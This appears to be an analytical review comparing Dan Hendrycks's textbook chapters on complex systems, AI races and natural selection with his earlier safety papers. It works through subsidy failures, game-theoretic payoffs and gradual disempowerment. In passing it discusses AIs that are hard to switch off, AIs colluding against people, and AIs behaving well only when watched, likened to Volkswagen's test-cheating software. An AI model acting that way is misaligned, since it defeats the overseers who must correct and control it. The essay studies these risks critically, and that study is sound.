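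Hendrycks says that the decision-makers' theory "did not capture all the complexities". The official inquiry's findings suggest a simpler explanation. Britain already had a similar scheme, and its energy department had warned in March 2011 that businesses might generate useless heat to earn more subsidy (Coghlin, O'Brien and MacLean, *The Report of the Independent Public Inquiry*, 2020). The department's remedy was tiering, which means paying a high rate for the first 1,314 hours a year, or 15 percent of the total, and a rate below the cost of fuel after that. Northern Ireland copied the scheme without the tiers. The inquiry's chairman said its consultants should have recommended tiering because the rate they proposed was above the cost of producing heat for some boilers (BBC News, 2020).

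Suppose a 100-kilowatt boiler burns fuel costing 4 pence per unit of heat and earns the owner 6 pence per unit. An owner who ran it all year would make £17,520, even if the building were empty. If the rate fell to 2 pence after 1,314 hours, the owner would make £2,628 by then and lose money on every further hour. Under Hendrycks's classification, this flaw was a puzzle, because officials only had to compare two prices.

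Northern Ireland eventually cut and capped the payments. The Audit Office reports that average monthly heat output fell 36 percent, from 100,080 kilowatt-hours in early 2017 to 64,246 in early 2021. Business closures during the pandemic may explain some of the drop. Even with tiering, the inquiry points out, owners could profit below the threshold, for instance by installing several oversized boilers and running each for only 1,314 hours.

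### Moving the stable state

Hendrycks explains such failures with the idea of a stable state. A complex system may return to its old condition after an intervention, just as gravity pulls back a ball that someone kicks up the side of a valley. In Mexico City, the stable state might be the amount people want to drive. He calls these explanations "largely speculative" and says they have not been rigorously proven. His caution is justified, because anyone can name a restoring force after an intervention has failed. To test the idea, someone would have to name the stable state before the intervention and predict how far the system would return to it.

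Hendrycks recommends changing a system's conditions so that it settles on its own into the state we want. The Netherlands did this in the 1970s when it built cycling routes that made many journeys safer and quicker by bike. People now make about 27 percent of trips there by bicycle, though he adds that flat terrain helps.

Game theory can make this advice precise. A Nash equilibrium is a stable state for players who respond to payoffs, and the restoring force is what a player gains by returning to it. Tiering moved the equilibrium for a business with an empty building from running the boiler all year to stopping after 1,314 hours. The penalty for informers turned the prisoners' game into a Stag Hunt, which added a second stable state alongside the first.

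A temporary push can have a lasting effect only if there is a second valley for the system to settle into. In the example of the 100 people who could cut their emissions, disapproval created a second valley. A subsidy that persuaded 60 of them could therefore end without undoing the change, but if it persuaded only 40, the change would not last. Without the disapproval, people would stop cutting whenever the subsidy ended. Hendrycks's advice to avoid pushing is therefore too general. New America's *Complexity and Global AI Governance* allows for cases where a temporary push works when it describes systems that suddenly shift from one "basin" to another.

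The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Hendrycks lists among the successes, shows both effects. He describes it as an agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but the original text only required industrial countries to halve their use of the main ones. From 1990 onwards, governments agreed to phase them out completely as they learned more and substitutes improved. The protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed outside, so staying outside became more costly as more countries joined, like free riding in the emissions example. It helped that a few producers made most of the chemicals. Companies that compete in AI can't yet replace the dangerous part of their product with a harmless substitute.

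### Competitive pressure

Hendrycks also recommends looking for systemic factors behind a problem instead of dealing with each symptom. He contrasts blaming the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people, on workers who let water into a pipe with blaming it on managers who had let safety standards slip. Northern Ireland's heating scheme supports his preference for the second kind of explanation. The missing tiers explain the overspending, but not why nobody added them even though Britain had already published the remedy. Coghlin and colleagues describe overburdened officials, a lack of project management and frequent staff changes without proper handovers, any of which could also harm later schemes.

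He thinks reducing competitive pressure might do more for AI safety than fixing individual products. He gives no way to measure the pressure, so it would be hard to tell whether a policy had reduced it. One possible measure, from the example of two labs, is how much a lab gains by skipping safety work when its rival takes care. In that example, the prize and the loss from a disaster were both 100, and the gain was 12. If a policy halved the prize, the gain would fall to 1.

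By this measure the policy removes more than nine-tenths of the pressure, yet both labs still skip safety work and the chance of disaster stays at 19 percent. The race ends for certain only when the prize falls below 40. If engineers instead made the products safer, so that each careless project carried a 5 percent risk rather than 10, the labs would still race, but the chance of disaster would fall to just under 10 percent. In this case, safer products lower the risk more than a large cut in pressure does. But Stafford and his colleagues found that safer products can also start a race, so neither approach is always better.

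Rittel and Webber argue that planners should settle a problem at as high a level as possible, because a small improvement lower down can make the larger problem harder to solve. But they also say that the more broadly planners state a problem, the harder it is to do anything about it. "Reduce competitive pressure" is a very broad statement of the problem, and the chapter on complex systems doesn't turn it into a policy.

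### Complexity as policy and as forecast

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) also try to derive policy from these ideas in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, which cites Hendrycks's textbook among the works that treat AI as a complex system. They ask regulators to act early and on a large scale, revise rules as conditions change, and require less evidence of danger before acting when harm could spread quickly. A journal has since published a peer-reviewed version, *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance*.

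Kolt and colleagues' best argument is about the harm from waiting. Suppose that acting now costs 100 and prevents all the damage from a possible flaw, while waiting ten days would show whether the flaw is real. If the damage starts at 10 and doubles every day, it reaches 10,240 by then, so acting now is worthwhile even if the flaw has only a 1 percent chance of being real. If the damage grows by 10 a day, it reaches only 110, and acting now is worthwhile only if the chance is above 91 percent. The argument depends on how fast harm spreads, which they link to how closely an AI is connected to other systems. They leave the thresholds for particular settings to later research.

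The heating schemes show a difficulty with their advice to keep revising the rules. Northern Ireland had offered businesses payments for 20 years, and some went to court when it cut the payments. When it announced tiering in September 2015, businesses rushed to apply before the new rules began in November. From 2013, if demand for Britain's scheme passed a set level, the rate for new applicants fell automatically, usually by 5 to 10 percent, with a month's notice. Coghlin and colleagues report that this prevented any significant overspending, though applications surged before each expected cut and then dropped. An AI regulator could announce in advance which test results would trigger stricter rules, but companies might then hurry to release models before those rules applied.

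Two other works use similar ideas to forecast harm. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, that accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden advance in AI. This scenario resembles Hendrycks's autonomous economy but includes other parts of society.

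Both forecasts are hard to model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as non-linear, but the pathway it describes is a chain in which capable AI leads to widespread use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need. A chain like this leaves out anything that might counteract these steps.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, makes that objection to Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios. He says the feedback loops in them only reinforce the danger, whereas people who see their influence shrinking would organise against it. Suppose, as an illustration, that AI makes 10 percent of a society's important decisions and its share grows by a quarter every year. After ten years it makes 93 percent of them. But if resistance slows the growth as the share rises, the share might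 level off at, say, 40 percent. Nobody knows how strong the resistance would be or whether it would come in time.

Hendrycks's own account of stable states supports the objection, since a society that resists well-meant reforms may also resist losing control to AI. But that resistance may not be peaceful. Jedlička expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives. Forecasts like these could contribute to the upheaval, because people act on what they expect.

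## What do the chapters add to the papers that came before?

Hendrycks had made much of the argument in both chapters before he wrote the textbook. He published at least one paper on AI safety every year from 2021 to 2023, some with colleagues, and the same claims and examples appear in several of them. His treatment of competition changed the most, growing from about a sentence in 2022 to the longest chapter of the book in 2024.

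### How competition moved to the centre

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote "X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" (2022) for people who do experiments on AI systems. It divides safety research into four areas, taken from "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" (2021), which Hendrycks wrote with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. Three areas concern the AI itself: making it withstand hazards, spotting hazards early, and giving it less dangerous aims. The fourth, systemic safety, concerns the AI's surroundings, including people who misuse it and institutions that make poor decisions.

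Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that causes in modern systems often run in circles, so an accident investigator learns more by asking how each of many factors contributed than by looking for a root cause that set off a chain of events, as older methods do. This is their main point about the setting in which AI is developed, and Hendrycks makes it again in Chapter 5 with the Bhopal gas leak. Pressure from competitors is only one item on their list of factors, which also includes staff attitudes, the size of the safety team and the frequency of inspections. They do answer one argument for racing, that a developer with good motives should get ahead of everyone else. They doubt that anyone could count on keeping a large lead, and say that racing would not necessarily reduce risk more than putting the same resources into safety research.

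Hendrycks had also covered complex systems, the subject of Chapter 5, in a 2022 post in the online series "Pragmatic AI Safety".

A year later, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed races as one of four main sources of risk, the same four that the textbook's first chapter uses. The three authors thought unchecked AI races were more likely than anything else to end in an existential catastrophe. As evidence that competition can kill people, they describe the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in 25 months and which could catch fire when hit from behind, and the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing rushed out to match Airbus and which crashed twice, killing 346 people.

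They then list disasters that happened when competition was low. Chernobyl was a state project, the space race had largely ended by the time of the Challenger explosion, and anthrax released from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 killed at least 66 people. These cases limit how much Hendrycks can expect from reducing competitive pressure, as he advises in Chapter 5. A developer without rivals could still leave a dangerous test to an unprepared night shift, as happened at Chernobyl.

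Hendrycks became more confident as he developed this theme. In 2022 he and Mazeika called the hazards they described speculative and noted that some estimates put the risk over the next century in single-digit percentages. A year later, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he wrote that by default altruistic AIs were unlikely to win out and people were unlikely to keep control of which AIs spread.

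| Claim | Where he made it before | What the textbook adds |
|---|---|---|
| Competition makes developers neglect safety | Hendrycks and Mazeika, briefly; Hendrycks and colleagues, at length | Payoff tables, the repeated game and the Attrition model |
| Leaders may knowingly risk extinction | Hendrycks and colleagues, with a risk of 10 percent | A figure of one-third, from Attrition |
| Automated retaliation could cause a flash war | Hendrycks and colleagues | Very little |
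| AI could make wars more likely | Hendrycks and colleagues, in separate remarks | Bargaining theory |
| Cooperation among AIs may harm people | *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | Nowak's rules, blackmail and the bribed coalition |
| Natural selection acts on AIs | *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | The Price equation in full, and the foxes |
| Parts of a system may subvert the whole | Hendrycks and Mazeika; *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* | Mitochondria, and a lesson in Chapter 5 |
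| Accidents rarely have a single cause | Hendrycks and Mazeika | The seven hallmarks and the documented policy failures |

### The race before it had payoffs

Hendrycks and colleagues mention "classic game-theoretic dilemmas" but make their case in prose. Their central example is a group of military leaders who think that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, perhaps extinction, and that not doing so carries a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They write that rational leaders may take the risk.

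Whether they should automate depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat, and also on the rival, which the example hardly describes. If defeat is a loss of 1 and extinction a loss of E, the expected loss from holding back is 0.99. If automation guaranteed victory, its expected loss would be 0.1E, and automating would be worthwhile if extinction was less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. But a rival that has also automated can still win. If the war is then even, the expected loss from automating is 0.1E + 0.9 × 0.5, and the threshold falls to 5.4.

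The table leaves out the case where the rival doesn't automate. If the war is even when neither side automates, and a side that automates alone has only a 1 percent chance of defeat, then automating alone is worthwhile when E is below about 4.9. Below 4.9 the two sides face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each automates whatever the other does and both would be better off if neither had. Above 5.4 neither automates. The danger comes from leaders who regard defeat as nearly as bad as extinction, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that people at war often do. They also repeat a report that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban crisis between one in three and even.

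Chapter 7 gives readers the tools for this calculation, but Hendrycks does not apply them to his military race.

The flash war scenario came almost complete from the 2023 overview. The evidence there includes the 2010 stock market crash, when trading programs reacted to one another and a trillion dollars of value vanished within minutes, and the night in 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles. Protocol required the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, to pass the warning on, but he judged it to be a false alarm. Having a human in the loop helped because he was willing to doubt the machine. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that MonsterMind, the American cyber program, was meant to block attacks automatically and might in future retaliate automatically.

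Bargaining theory is the largest addition to this part of the argument. The 2023 overview already claims that leaders would start wars more readily if they no longer had to face "body bags returning home", and that new weapons would make war more likely by making the balance of power harder to judge. Bargaining theory supports the first claim but only partly supports the second, because uncertainty can also widen the range of acceptable bargains.

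One danger in the overview, that AI may help attackers hide who they are, doesn't fit a model with two sides. Suppose a state would gain 5 units from a cyberattack and lose 20 if the victim retaliated. The attack is worthwhile if the chance of being identified is below 25 percent, so a tool that cut this chance from 60 to 20 percent would remove the deterrent. The victim might also retaliate against an innocent third country and widen the war.

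The 2023 papers also had a better example for one of Hendrycks's weaker claims in Chapter 7, that a group can get a bad result even when its members share a goal. The forest example does not show this. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* uses Schelling's example of a seminar that people attend only if enough others do. Suppose 10 people return if at least 15 came last time, and another 20 return only if at least 20 did. All 30 can meet indefinitely. If illness keeps 11 of them at home one week, only 19 attend, so the 20 drop out, and the remaining 10 are too few to continue. The seminar ends even though all 30 wanted it to go on. One message promising to return would have saved it, so this is a failure of coordination, like the traffic jam.

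### Selection, with and without the mathematics

Most of the chapter's account of evolution comes from the 2023 paper on natural selection. That paper already included Lewontin's conditions, the liver fluke, Fisher's theorem and the AI that is hard to switch off. In it, Hendrycks also argued that reciprocity, reputation, kinship and group loyalty could all lead AIs to cooperate with one another and exclude people. He wrote that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and that AIs may come to see people the same way.

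The chapter corrects a mistake in the 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which states that kin selection happens only when the ratio of cost to benefit is greater than relatedness. The ratio has to be smaller than relatedness. Taken literally, the 2023 version would imply that AIs should always help people, because their relatedness to us is zero and any cost makes the ratio greater than zero. The paper concludes the opposite, so this was presumably a slip.

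He also narrowed the definition of selfishness. In 2023, he defined selfish behaviour as spreading an individual's information "often at the expense of others". The textbook's definition requires that expense to others, which makes it harder to establish that AIs will be selfish. In 2023 he also treated bacteria that kill themselves to feed their neighbours as a case of apparent altruism, and explained only in an appendix how a sacrifice could count as selfish from the information's point of view. The textbook includes that viewpoint in the main text.

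He dropped some useful caution in the other direction. The 2023 paper names the Price equation without writing it out, but its appendix gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, following Godfrey-Smith. A trait is certain to evolve by natural selection if three things hold:

- Individuals differ in the trait.
- Individuals with more of it leave more information behind, at least partly because of the trait itself.
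- Successors keep these differences, and nothing in their development pushes the trait in a particular direction.

The second condition excludes traits that only accompany a useful one. In the three-agent example, the developers copied the most autonomous agent for the quality of its code, so they were not selecting for autonomy in this sense. The third condition excludes cases like the one where the developers retrained every successor to be less autonomous. Natural selection might still act in such cases, but the conditions no longer guarantee it.

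This matters for the paper's main historical evidence, Hendrycks's claim that the most successful AIs have had fewer and fewer safety properties. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games, and language models' abilities then surprised even their developers. The trend is real, but developers probably chose each new method because it worked better, and the opacity was a side effect. If so, they would not resist a method that worked equally well and was easier to inspect.

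The textbook's example is OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier described this change more dramatically, writing that the good intentions of people at OpenAI and Anthropic "do not stand a chance" against evolutionary pressures. In the textbook, Hendrycks concedes that no selection event took place.

### What the chapter leaves behind

More than a third of the main text of *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* is about ways to resist natural selection. Hendrycks considers better training objectives, a "moral parliament" in which an AI simulates a debate among delegates of rival moral theories, and an "artificial conscience" that blocks immoral actions. He says that each has weaknesses and that they should be used together. Much of this material belongs in the textbook's other chapters, on single systems, values and governance,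 so the division makes sense. But someone who reads only Chapter 7 will learn about the problem and few of the proposed remedies.

The chapter also repeats little of his defence against objections. One objection is that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. He replies that this depends on three things being true: reasoning can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and AIs will act on them. Someone who gave each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should be only about 51 percent confident of all three. He adds that even a sincere moral code may not protect people, since an AI that wanted to maximise total pleasure might replace them with digital minds that use fewer resources.

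Hendrycks's reply to the domestication objection is stronger than the remark about biological theory that Boudry and Friederich criticise. Selection removes a trait only when the trait shows. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests, and the anthropologist Christopher Boehm observed that human bullies often restrain themselves when others might punish them. The keeper who removed the litters of thieving foxes would face the same problem. If he watched the common store half the time, foxes that stole only when he was away would get half the benefit of theft. They would raise 2.5 cubs on average, against 2 for an honest fox, and he would never catch them.

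Hendrycks also argues that companies don't choose freely, because they must select AIs that keep them competitive. He would therefore call most industrial AI development natural selection, even though people make the choices. This is a fair point about competitive pressure, but calling the process natural selection doesn't let us predict which traits will spread, which was Boudry and Friederich's complaint. He writes that a critic who considers selection negligible must show that AIs adapt slowly, that there are few kinds of them and that competition is weak. He overlooks that selection can be strong and still favour docility, as it did in domestic dogs.

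The textbook also gives less detail on the AI Leviathan. It leaves open how people could secure a symbiotic relationship with it, whereas in 2023 Hendrycks suggested designing AIs that could spread or function properly only if people were doing well. He based the idea on coral, which shelters algae and receives up to 90 percent of the organic matter they make. He admitted that AIs might evolve a way around any such dependence, since an AI that could do without people would have an advantage.

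He also argued that the Leviathan can work only if no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. Having many AIs doesn't guarantee this. If each AI has half the power of the next strongest, the others combined are always weaker than the strongest, however many there are. If each has two-thirds of the power of the next strongest, the second and third together are enough to outweigh the first.

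### Do the additions strengthen the argument?

The chapters strengthen the earlier argument most where they state a condition that could fail. In the earlier work, Hendrycks and colleagues could say only that careful developers would lose to careless ones. When the chapters specify payoffs, a critic can ask whether all the developers would prefer mutual restraint and how large a penalty would change their choice. Bargaining theory lets critics question claims about war in the same way. Hendrycks said in the textbook's introduction that he wanted to replace implicit models with explicit ones, and in this respect he succeeded.

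The evidence about AI changed much less than the theory. The tables are mostly about thieves, group projects and warring tribes, and the Attrition model is the main case where Hendrycks puts a number on an AI race. For AI companies and weapons, he relies largely on the kinds of example he used in 2023, such as chatbots released in a hurry, MonsterMind and the history of OpenAI. A reader who doubted then that these cases fitted the theory would now understand the theory better but have little new reason to think that it fits.

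The claim that a system's parts can subvert the whole has the longest history. Hendrycks and Mazeika trace it to the 2021 paper and to John Gall's *The Systems Bible*, and illustrate it with company departments that gain power and pull the company away from its original goals. In 2023, Hendrycks added the example of gut bacteria, which help with digestion but can multiply out of control after antibiotics. He also noted that one American agency had promoted cheese while another urged people to eat less saturated fat. The textbook's example of mitochondria is a more precise case of conflict, but it doesn't show how often an AI's sub-agents would behave this way.

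Chapter 5 has better examples of failure than the earlier papers. In 2023, Hendrycks used an anecdote about colonial Delhi, where the government paid for dead cobras, so people bred them for the reward and released them when the payments ended. The chapter uses Mexico City's driving ban and Northern Ireland's heating subsidy, which are documented in data and official reports. Its hallmarks of complex systems mostly add vocabulary, since Hendrycks and Mazeika had already argued without them that accidents have many interacting causes.

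That 2022 paper also sets a stricter standard for judging progress than any of the chapter's five lessons. It asks researchers to measure both a model's safety and its general ability, because a more capable model often scores better on safety tests without making anyone safer overall. Suppose existing models gain half a point at detecting unfamiliar images for every point they gain in image-recognition accuracy. A method that adds 4 points of accuracy and 2 of detection only follows that trend, while one that adds 2 points of detection and leaves accuracy unchanged improves safety relative to ability. Other laboratories can check the result.
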